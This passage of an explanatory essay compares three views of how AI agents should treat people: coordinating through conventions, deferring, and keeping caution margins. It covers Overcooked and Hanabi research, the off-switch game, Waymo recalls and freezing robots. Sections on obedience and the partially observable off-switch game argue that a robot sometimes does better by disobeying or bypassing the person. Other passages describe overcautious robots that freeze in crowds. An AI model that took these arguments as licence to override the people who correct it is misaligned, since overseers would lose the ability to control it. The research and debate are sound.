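hidden reward = w₁ × (onions picked up) + w₂ × (tomatoes picked up) + w₃ × (soups delivered) + …

The developer draws the weights at random, trains one partner for each set, and throws out partners that behave alike. A partner might favor tomatoes or avoid deliveries. The final agent trains with both these partners and ordinary ones, and still learns to maximize the game's own score.

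The study then tested agents with a scripted cook that keeps putting tomatoes in the pot. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 15.6 with this cook, and the agent trained with hidden preferences scored 277.9. In games with human volunteers, the new agent put the wrong ingredient into a pot of tomatoes 0.21 times a game, compared with 0.37 for Fictitious Co-Play, and was the only one that ever added the missing tomatoes. With people who preferred onions, it scored almost as well as the Fictitious Co-Play agent (340 compared with 344). People also ranked it as the most helpful in a free-play session where they weren't told to score highly.

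### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

Most of these agents practised with many partners in a single kitchen. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced Cross-Environment Co-Play, which varies both. First, they train partners by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens and keep early, middle and late versions of each. Six partners go into the training pool. Then they train the final agent with random partners in random kitchens, to maximize

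the average of J(A, B; m) over partners B and kitchens m, minus λ × (prediction error)

where λ sets the weight of the last term. The prediction error measures how badly the agent forecasts the next state of the kitchen. That state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent can't forecast it well without learning something about the partner.

Zhang and colleagues added this term because an earlier attempt to vary partners and kitchens together had failed with standard networks. Without the term, their agents did clearly worse with separately trained partners. The trained agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, though it was trained without human play.

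In the human study, 73 people played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each played one 200-step game with each of six types of agent, in random order. Cross-Environment Co-Play earned a significantly higher average score than the other five, which included Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, and self-play across many kitchens. People also rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less often in the way. It achieved these results at a disadvantage, because it had not trained in either kitchen, while four of the other methods had trained in them.

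A greater variety of partners does not seem to explain the result. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool would act in the same situation. On a scale where 0 means that all partners act alike, their own pool scored 0.30, Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and Sarkar and colleagues' 0.43. The most varied pool did not produce the best agent, which suggests that an agent learns something from unfamiliar kitchens that it doesn't learn from many conventions for one kitchen. But the measure covers only the five standard kitchens, and the methods also differed in other ways.

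### Language models that write the policy

Chirra and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, had language models write programs to play the game with strangers, rather than training a network on it. Each model got a description of the rules, a place to write and run code, and two hours to write its program. It could test the program only in self-play, and had no access to the internet or the game's source code. The finished program then played without further help from the model. Each model did this six times, with differently worded instructions.

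The table gives average scores between separate runs in the six test kitchens of Overcooked V2.

| How a cook learns the recipe | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the partner cook (small kitchen) | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Watching the partner cook (wide kitchen) | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |
| Pressing a costly button (small kitchen) | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
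| Pressing a costly button (ring) | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Building a code during play (small kitchen) | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Building a code during play (wide kitchen) | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In the last two kitchens, the programs settled on a shared convention by signalling one, detecting when the partner departed from it, and trying another. While preparing its program, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners to test it against, in effect creating its own small partner population.

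The results were similar in the card game Yokai. With nine cards, the best earlier method scored 4.8 when agents from separate runs played together, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3. In a harder version in which players can forget cards, earlier methods scored almost nothing and Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in 25 games of that version.

Anything the models may have read about these games probably doesn't explain the scores. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method in all of them. Chirra and colleagues also built two new kitchens, where paired agents from separate runs of plain self-play scored 31 and 36, while the programs scored between 45 and 77, depending on the model and the kitchen.

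Many human groups agree on conventions before they start, and a language model can read them. A written description of the H-group conventions improved every model's Hanabi score with the Will-Hanabi bot. The score of GPT-6 Astra's programs rose from 12.09 to 19.98, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. The description did not consistently improve scores with the bots trained on human games, and Claude Fable 5.1's score with them fell from 19.34 to 18.17. So written conventions help with partners who follow them closely, but the agent still needs to know whether its partner does.

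In Hanabi, the programs scored lower with each other than the best neural networks do, perhaps because it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game has revealed. Chirra and colleagues therefore combined the two. In their hybrid method, a neural network learns by self-play but pays a penalty when it departs from the move the program would make:

total loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss

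The program supplies the conventions, and the network learns to play well within them. Hybrids built on GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 24.14 when paired with hybrids from separate runs, 21.75 with the bots trained on human games, and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot. That last score is higher than the Will-Hanabi bot gets when it plays with itself.

An experiment by Chirra and colleagues, which gave the same models two different goals, bears directly on whether the fault lies in training. Stronger models wrote more compatible programs when told to do well with independent partners. When told only to maximize the self-play score, they scored higher with their own copies but showed a larger gap with other runs, which means they formed more private conventions. Whether a more capable agent is a better partner therefore depends in large part on what the developer tells it to maximize. This supports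 the first view, but greater capability could make the problem worse if developers keep the self-play objective.

The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how well the programs would work with people. Two runs of one model may also agree because they share everything the model learned from text. Programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 worked well together too, but those models probably learned from much of the same text. That shared text could help the programs coordinate with people, who wrote most of it. But Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective real-world coordination with people.

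### When the partner falls outside the training range

An agent that does well on average with its training partners may still do badly with a partner unlike any of them, as the Fictitious Co-Play agent's score with the tomato cook shows.

Adding more partners helps only if they differ in the right ways. The developer has to decide whether to vary random seeds, skill levels, blocked positions or a preference for tomatoes, and each choice is a guess about people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of partners and kitchens in training limits their method. Even a good pool may miss much of what people do. Sarkar and colleagues' final agent had learned eight conventions, but only 2,349 of the 5,000 situations it encountered with people clearly fitted one of them, although some of the others may have fitted several equally well.

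*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* offers a partial answer by proving that, for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would produce it. A pool with enough hidden rewards could therefore stand in for any person who plays in a fixed way. But people change how they play as they get used to a partner, which the proof doesn't cover. In practice, the developer also has to choose which events the hidden rewards can include, so the pool won't represent preferences about anything else.

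Even a pool that contains every kind of person may contain them in the wrong proportions. An agent that practised at the bridge with too few drivers who go will underestimate the danger on a real road.

Knowing many conventions also helps little when the agent can't tell which one its partner follows. Suppose the developer trains the agent with four equally common kinds of driver, each following a different rule: "eastbound first", "westbound first", "first to arrive goes first" or "larger vehicle first". The agent is heading east, arrived first and has the larger vehicle. Three of the four kinds of driver will wait for it, but the "westbound first" driver will go, so the agent has a 25% chance of crashing if it goes. The average penalty is 25 for going and 1.75 for waiting, so a well-trained agent waits. It would learn to go only if fewer than about 2% of the drivers in training followed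 "westbound first".

Training with everyone produces an agent that nearly always gives way in brief encounters where a clash would be very harmful. Supporters of the first view can fairly reply that most encounters last longer. In a kitchen, for example, the agent can watch its partner for a few seconds and adjust, and a mistake wastes only a little time.

### Why these methods assume a shared goal

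In all the games above, both players share one score. This makes the research much easier, because the developer can train the agent to find its best response, the action that scores highest given what the partner does, without worrying that this will harm the partner. The proofs also depend on the shared score. Other-Play is the best reply to Other-Play only because both designers want the same thing, and Hu and colleagues leave extending Off-Belief Learning to conflicting interests for later work.

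The bridge example shows a problem with this assumption. Some practice partners will be timid drivers who always wait, and an agent that minimizes only its own losses will learn to go every time it meets one. Training meant to make the agent a good partner for anyone then teaches it to take advantage of people who give way.

Giving both parties the same score doesn't solve this. The joint loss is 1 whether the agent waits or the person does, so the agent has no reason to take turns. Freezing the practice partners removes another check on the agent, because a frozen partner doesn't start resisting if it always has to wait.

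Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee a policy that fits its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare. The study with hidden preferences comes closest to addressing this, since its practice partners want things that the agent doesn't. But the agent is still rewarded only for the game's score. It learned to help with tomato soup because the soup also earns points. If the soup earned none, the same training would give the agent no reason to help.

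## Second view: the agent should give way

On the second view, an agent should give way to people without needing a reward for it. When its plan conflicts with what a person is doing, claiming or asking for, the person takes priority.

One argument for deference is that people bear the physical risk. A crash at the one-lane bridge costs the owner of an empty driverless car some money, but it could kill the driver coming the other way. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reasoned along these lines in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the department's complaint that the cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present".

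Supporters of deference also appeal to consent. The other driver never agreed to "eastbound first" or any other rule from the agent's training, so if one side has to drop its rule, they think it should be the agent.

People also know things about their own aims that the agent doesn't. Researchers have studied this argument for giving way most closely, because they can model it as a simple game.

### The off-switch game

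Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants to do whatever is best for one person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, and the robot has only an estimate. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
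- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average. A person who never errs allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

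But as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes, the robot can't always trust the person to choose rationally. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Asking is therefore better than acting as long as e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would yield 9 and asking 9.5 − 10e, so asking would be better only if the person erred less than 5% of the time. When a bad action loses as much as a good one gains, the robot should ask whenever the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

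Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler isn't competent to correct it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

In practice, people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the chance that the person allows the action at

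1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 5, the person in the example errs about 12% of the time and asking yields 4.8. Asking stops being worthwhile at a β of about 25.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with its next best option, the robot's gain from asking is

σ² × s − |μ| × c,

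where s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The more uncertain the robot is, the more it gains from asking. If it treats the person as someone who presses the switch at a fixed rate whatever it proposes, s is zero and it never gains anything. An agent that sees people only as moving obstacles has no reason to defer to them under this argument, however accurately it predicts their movements.

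Making a robot less sure of itself makes it easier to correct, but a robot that is too unsure can't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from too much uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

The game fits a principal better than a bystander, because it assumes that the robot wants what is best for the person at the switch. An agent at the bridge that counts only its own side's losses gains from learning what the other driver will do, but not from learning what would be best for that driver. If there is a 5% chance that the driver goes, the agent does better to wait, at an average loss of 1.95. If it could hold back long enough to see the driver's choice, it would go only when the driver waited, and its average loss would fall to 0.05 plus any loss from the delay. This fails if the driver is also holding back to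 see what the agent does, because then neither moves.

### When obedience costs the person something

A robot that asks before acting still relies on its own ideas about what to do. A simpler form of deference is to follow every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares robots that always obey with robots that use a person's orders to work out what the person wants and then act on that.

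Suppose a passenger prefers quiet roads but carelessly orders the fast, noisy road on one morning in five. A car that always obeys takes the quiet road 80% of the time. A car of the second kind learns from past orders and soon takes the quiet road every morning. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with an accurate model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

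Now suppose the passenger orders the fast road one morning in five to drop a child at a school there. A car whose model includes only speed and noise gets the same orders as before, again attributes the fast-road orders to carelessness, and takes the quiet road. It is now wrong one morning in five, while the obedient car is never wrong.

Milli and colleagues found this reversal in their simulations. A robot whose model left out features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, and still did better than the robot that simply obeyed. They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

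A wrong assumption about how often the person errs can do less harm. A robot that picks the preferences that best fit the person's orders acts the same whatever error rate it assumes, but one that also considers what it expected people to want can go wrong if the assumed rate is wrong.

Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether any preferences in its model could explain each one. An order for a road exactly halfway between two others in both speed and noise fails this check, since anyone who cares about speed or noise would prefer one of the others. If too many orders fail, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this recovered some of what the robot lost when its model left features out. But the check wouldn't catch the school run, because some passengers do prefer fast roads.

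"Should Robots Be Obedient?" recommends robots that can eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that "err on the side of obedience" for now. That advice suits an agent that models people badly. It also suits brief encounters, because an agent needs many orders to learn what someone wants, and even more if the person is erratic. A driver at the bridge may wave to the agent once and never meet it again.

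### Later work on assistance games

The off-switch game is a small assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to learn the reward from what the person does. Most earlier research used small grids and about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* increased the number of possible goals to about 10⁴⁰⁰, to get closer to the variety of things people want.

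With that many goals, one action can have many explanations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a person's behaviour as a signal that depends on both their tastes and how much they err, and the assistant can observe neither. The passenger's orders to take the fast road, for example, could come from carelessness or from a purpose missing from the car's model, and counting the orders won't show which.

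*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a person and an assistant can do together by learning over many rounds. The person sees the state of the world, but the assistant sees only the person's actions. The paper's algorithms guarantee the pair about 63% of what the best joint plan would have earned, minus a shortfall that, averaged per round, becomes small over many rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case limit, and many real tasks may be much easier. But the guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, over many rounds, so it has little bearing on meetings between strangers.

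All this assumes that the person has better information than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when each sees only part of the situation, the agent may do better by bypassing the person, even if the person is perfectly rational.

Suppose a delivery robot wants to cross a yard. A dog is in the yard on half of all days and, independently, is in a bad mood on half of all days. Crossing is worth 3, or −10 if the dog is there and in a bad mood. The robot can see whether the dog is there. The owner, who is indoors, knows only the dog's mood. If the robot asks every day, the owner refuses on every bad-mood day, including those when the yard is empty, and the average value is 1.5. If the robot asks only when it sees the dog, and otherwise crosses without asking, the average rises to 2.25.

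The robot could avoid this problem by telling the owner that the yard is empty, but that takes time and a shared way of communicating, which an agent on the road often lacks. Even so, the example doesn't justify ignoring people in general. When the dog is there, the owner has the information that matters, so the robot still does best by asking.

### Instructions, claims of priority and apparent aims

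On the road, giving way can mean following an instruction, respecting someone's claim to go first, or making room for what a person seems to be trying to do. In each case, the agent has to interpret the person correctly before it can defer.

Even when a person states what they want, the agent has to recognise who is giving the instruction, whom it is for and how long it lasts. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over their response to people directing traffic by hand at intersections. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then briefly lost sight of the officer. Rivers reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo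 finished updating the software on November 6.

The car could obey an officer but stop deferring too soon. Drivers know that an officer who disappears behind a truck hasn't cancelled the order to stop. A car needs to remember the order and work out what would end it, such as a wave from the officer or a colleague taking over. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that someone who isn't a police officer might wave the car through a red light. Obeying anyone with a raised arm would be dangerous, so the car also has to judge who has the authority to direct it.

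People often claim priority without telling anyone what to do. The California Highway Patrol did this on November 6, 2026, when officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. They used a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights typically weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a driverless Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap, and the car went back to its place in the line. Rivers adds that the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

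A car may normally move into free space beside slow vehicles, but here the officers' driving made that space off limits. Hogan recalls being confused by the first traffic break they encountered, but slowing down and staying behind the patrol cars anyway. So an unfamiliar claim of priority can be clear enough to act on even if a driver doesn't know what the officers are doing. The Waymo could not just wait for clearer instructions, since the Highway Patrol said it had no contact with the company before or after the incident.

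An agent can also fail by giving way when nobody is asking it to. Waymo's cars have features that stop them from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do. Waymo described the resulting fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus mistakenly calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

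When a person gives no instruction and makes no claim, the agent can only defer to what they seem to want. Someone standing at the kerb may be about to cross or may be waiting for a friend. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a formal reason why it is hard to infer what people want from what they do. What an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, which includes what they would have done in other circumstances.

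Suppose a driver slows down as the agent arrives at the bridge, and half the drivers it meets there intend to let it go first. If drivers slow down 90% of the time when they intend to wait and 10% of the time when they don't, there is a 90% chance that this driver will wait. If they slow down 90% of the time either way, because the bridge is narrow, the chance is still 50%. The agent sees the same movement in both cases. Even in the first case, there is a 10% chance that the driver goes, about five times the threshold at which the agent should wait.

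Waymo says its fleet is involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so these incidents don't indicate how often such cars misread people. They do show that "give way" is an incomplete instruction for an agent. At the bridge, a deferential agent doesn't need to predict what the other driver will do, because stopping is usually safe there either way. But near an officer or a school bus, the agent has to understand the situation to know what giving way would involve.

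### When people's claims conflict

People also want incompatible things from the agent, so giving way to one may harm another. The cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus increased the risk to any child crossing in front of it. At the bridge, an agent with three cars queuing behind it makes four vehicles wait each time it lets an oncoming car through. If each vehicle's wait counts as a loss of 1, the agent imposes a loss of 4 to spare someone a loss of 1. A steady stream of oncoming traffic could hold up the queue indefinitely, even if nobody was trying to exploit the agent.

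The off-switch game can't settle such conflicts because it includes only one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second to future work. Telling the agent to obey its principal doesn't settle them either. A passenger may well know best how much their own time is worth, but that gives them no authority over the other driver's safety.

Supporters of deference can reply that the agent needs a ranking of claims, and that traffic rules already supply much of one. An officer's instruction overrides a traffic light, for example. Waymo's remedy for the school bus fault also ranks claims. Its cars are now meant to put staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way. But a ranking is useful only if the car recognises which claims are present, and Waymo's remedy may not have been enough. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a new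 inquiry in November 2026 into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy. Investigators want to know whether the update failed.

When no rule applies, the argument from physical risk suggests that the agent should give way to whoever could lose most, not whoever is most insistent. If a driver honks behind the agent while a pedestrian is in front of it, the driver may lose a few seconds, but the pedestrian could lose their life. The agent should stay where it is, even though this means not giving way to the driver.

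This works well when the stakes are so unequal, but sometimes both people are in danger. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car while a motorcyclist follows close behind, braking hard to protect the cyclist endangers the motorcyclist. To choose well, the agent has to estimate how each of them will react and how badly each could be hurt. It still needs those predictions if it defers to one of them. An agent that predicts people badly will do better if it has left enough room beforehand.

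## Third view: the agent should keep a caution margin

Supporters of the third view say an agent should keep a caution margin everywhere, not only where people's claims conflict. They argue that an agent need not predict a person if it stays safe against everything the person might reasonably do. At the one-lane bridge, the agent would need to know which rule the driver follows to predict the driver, but it can keep a margin by knowing only a limit, such as the soonest the driver could arrive. That limit is the same whether the driver believes in "eastbound first" or has never heard of it, so the approach suits an agent that learned its habits from copies of itself.

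The argument depends on the word "reasonably", because no agent can be safe against everything. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a highway. Nothing it does can stop one of them from swerving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. The developer therefore has to decide what the margin should cover. They can assume fixed limits on how people behave, work out every position a person could reach, or measure how wrong the agent's past predictions were.

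### Fixed assumptions about other drivers

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, call their version Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that a car's software can check. The simplest one gives the distance a car should keep from the car in front:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

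Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a before it responds and then brakes by at least b, and that the front car never brakes harder than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its stopping distance after that. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while braking. A negative result counts as zero.

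Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates by up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s². If the front car may brake at 8 m/s², the gap is

7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres.

Changing only the assumption about the front car has a large effect:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap the rear car must keep |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 13.8 m |
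| 8 m/s² | 27.8 m |
| No limit | 41.9 m |

The distance in the last row allows for the front car stopping instantly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally at such distances. Traffic can flow at the distance in the first row, but a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² violates its braking assumption, and the agent could then hit them from behind.

The formula comes with a rule that when the gap becomes too short, the rear car has the response time to react and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This rule provably prevents the rear car from hitting the front car, because the gap must become too short before a collision can happen, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the required response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a machine-checked proof that no collisions occur, and turns the model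 into code for testing in simulation.

But the proof holds only while the front car stays within the assumed limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set those limits, so everyone knows what they may assume about others. The braking limit would then work much like a convention, but one set by a public rule instead of a private training run.

When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, much can depend on such an assumption. If both are travelling at 10 m/s, with the same response, acceleration and braking as before, the safe distance is 43.8 metres, which is enough only if both cars brake. A driver who thinks it is their turn to cross the bridge may not brake at all, and the agent is then safe only if it can stop before the narrow part.

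### Every position the person could reach

An agent can assume less about a person by calculating their reachable set, which contains every position they could get to by a given time. It then chooses a path that stays outside the set at every moment. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier planner that treats each person's reachable set as an obstacle that grows with time.

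Suppose the agent needs 4 seconds to cross the bridge. The oncoming car is travelling at 10 m/s and can accelerate at 3 m/s², so in that time it could cover

10 × 4 + ½ × 3 × 4² = 64 metres.

The agent crosses only if the other car is more than 64 metres from the bridge. It doesn't need to know the driver's rule or intentions, and it is safe as long as it has the car's speed and acceleration right. If oncoming cars keep arriving less than 64 metres apart, though, it never crosses.

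Reachable sets grow quickly, especially for people on foot, who can change direction at any moment. Someone who can move at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 13 square metres after one second, and 113 square metres after three. The developer can shrink the set by ruling out unlikely movements, such as suddenly turning back, but safety then depends again on an assumption about how people behave.

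### Margins set from past encounters

A developer can also use records of what people have done. At the bridge, the agent needs evidence that the driver's chance of going is below the 2% threshold. Suppose it has a record of n comparable encounters in which the other driver always waited. If the true chance of going is p, a record this clean turns up with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

At the threshold, p = 2/101, and with n = 150, this comes to just under 5%, so about 150 encounters in which no driver goes are enough for a 95% upper bound just below the threshold. After only 50 such encounters, the evidence is weak, because drivers who go 2% of the time would produce the same record 37% of the time. If one driver in the record did go, the agent needs about 240 encounters for the same bound.

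Comparable encounters are hard to find because the agent needs to know how drivers behave when it is about to go, and encounters in which it stopped well short of the bridge don't show this. To collect the right record itself, it would have to take the risk it is trying to measure. It could watch human drivers cross instead, but people may treat a driverless car differently. The bound is also an average over everyone in the record, so it could hide a small group of drivers who nearly always go.

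For rarer events, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and think society will demand that machines be a thousand times safer. To show this with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 3 billion hours without a fatal accident. They add that any change to the planning software would mean repeating the test. This is one of their reasons for preferring provable rules to test mileage.

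Conformal prediction applies similar reasoning to the size of an agent's errors. It works with any predictor, including a poor one:

1. The developer collects n encounters that the predictor did not train on, and measures how far each prediction was from what the person did.
2. The developer picks an acceptable failure rate α and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the error in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
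3. The agent keeps at least this distance from the person's predicted path, on top of its normal clearance.

With 99 encounters and a failure rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the next encounter comes from the same source as those 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin. Huang and colleagues give a short proof of this coverage guarantee. The guarantee holds even with a bad predictor, but the margin is larger.

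The guarantee is an average over all the sets of encounters the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can give too small a margin. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a stricter guarantee that allows for this. The developer needs 49 encounters for 98% coverage on average, but 149 to be 95% sure that this particular margin covers at least 98% of future errors, and the margin then has to be the largest of the 149 errors. This nearly matches the number at the bridge because the calculation is almost the same, with an error larger than all 149 as the event that hasn't happened yet.

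### Why the guarantee weakens when people react

The proof holds only if past and future encounters are interchangeable, and they no longer are once the agent changes its behaviour and people respond. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car. Recordings of the crossing don't show what the pedestrian would do if the car accelerated. The problem is circular because the margin shapes the agent's plan, the plan affects the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's behaviour determines how large the margin should have been.

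*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the coverage a margin loses depends only on how far the distribution of errors shifts. If the agent's new behaviour changes 5% of the distribution, a margin meant to cover 95% of cases may cover only 90%. If people don't react to the agent's new plan, the margin loses no coverage.

The shift can make a margin too large as well as too small. Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that steer around each other and set the margin once, using recordings from before any vehicle kept one. In tests with two vehicles, they accepted a 15% chance that the other vehicle would be outside its predicted zone, but it was outside only 0.3% of the time. The margin was far too cautious, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles that all kept margins, they accepted a 10% chance, but the actual rate was 40%.

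### The freezing robot problem

Even a margin with a sound guarantee can leave an agent with nowhere to go. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. With one person for every two square metres, 80-centimetre margins around each person have a combined area as large as the whole floor, even before adding the robot's own width.

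More accurate predictions let a robot keep a smaller margin around each person, but even perfect predictions don't solve the problem of freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies over-cautious predictions as one cause, because together they can block every path. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains why accuracy isn't enough by imagining a robot that knows in advance the exact path everyone will take. The size of the room is fixed, and the robot treats the paths as fixed too, so each extra person can only take away free space. The robot's best route therefore keeps getting worse as the crowd grows, and any uncertainty about the paths makes it worse still.

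Even a few people can cause the problem. If friends are walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, an accurate forecast of where they would walk without it shows no gap between them. The robot therefore goes all the way around the group, even though the friends would have stepped apart to let it through.

A serious objection to the third view is that the agent's caution can itself create danger. In one of Trautman's trials in a university cafeteria, the robot ran into a wall while trying to keep clear of people.

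### Counting on people to make room

Trautman and Krause reply that the robot's model leaves out what they call joint collision avoidance, which people do all the time. When two people approach each other in a crowd, both adjust their paths, and a gap opens that neither could have found alone. Trautman and Krause want the robot to plan for this.

In their model, the robot considers combinations of paths, one for each person and one for itself. The probability of a combination is proportional to

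(how likely each path is on its own) × (a factor for every pair at every moment).

The factor for a pair at distance d is 1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²), where h sets what counts as close. With α at 0.99, it is 0.01 for two people in the same spot and about 0.87 when they are 2h apart. Combinations in which people nearly collide become very unlikely, and those in which everyone moves slightly to make room become more likely. The robot finds the most likely combination and follows its own path in it. It repeats this about ten times a second.

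Trautman considered assuming that people would get out of the robot's way, but rejected this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, both the robot and the people give way.

The cafeteria trials tested the idea on lunchtime crowds over 488 runs. The robot had to travel six metres at no more than 0.3 m/s. Trautman followed it, pressed an emergency stop if a collision seemed imminent, and counted any run he stopped this way as unsafe.

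| Planner | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Predicts people well but doesn't expect them to make room | 63% of 126 |
| Expects people to make room, with simpler predictions | 28% of 89 |
| Expects people to make room, with the better predictions | 19% of 108 |

The second planner did better than the first despite its simpler predictions, so in this crowd expecting cooperation mattered more than forecasting individual paths well. The first planner often made the robot creep along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. A simpler planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, made no progress when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, every planner tested became unsafe in most runs. Trautman both designed the cooperative planners and decided when to press the stop button, so a repeat with an independent observer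 would be valuable. Still, a few doubtful stops could not easily explain the gap between 63% and 19%.

However, a robot that keeps a margin around everyone's reachable set is safe whatever they do, and it loses that guarantee if it relies on people to step aside. Someone looking at their phone may not. Trautman answers that the robot keeps watching and goes around a person once it is clear that they won't yield. This is reasonable at 0.3 m/s, when the robot can stop almost at once, but a car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 28 metres to stop after it detects that someone won't yield.

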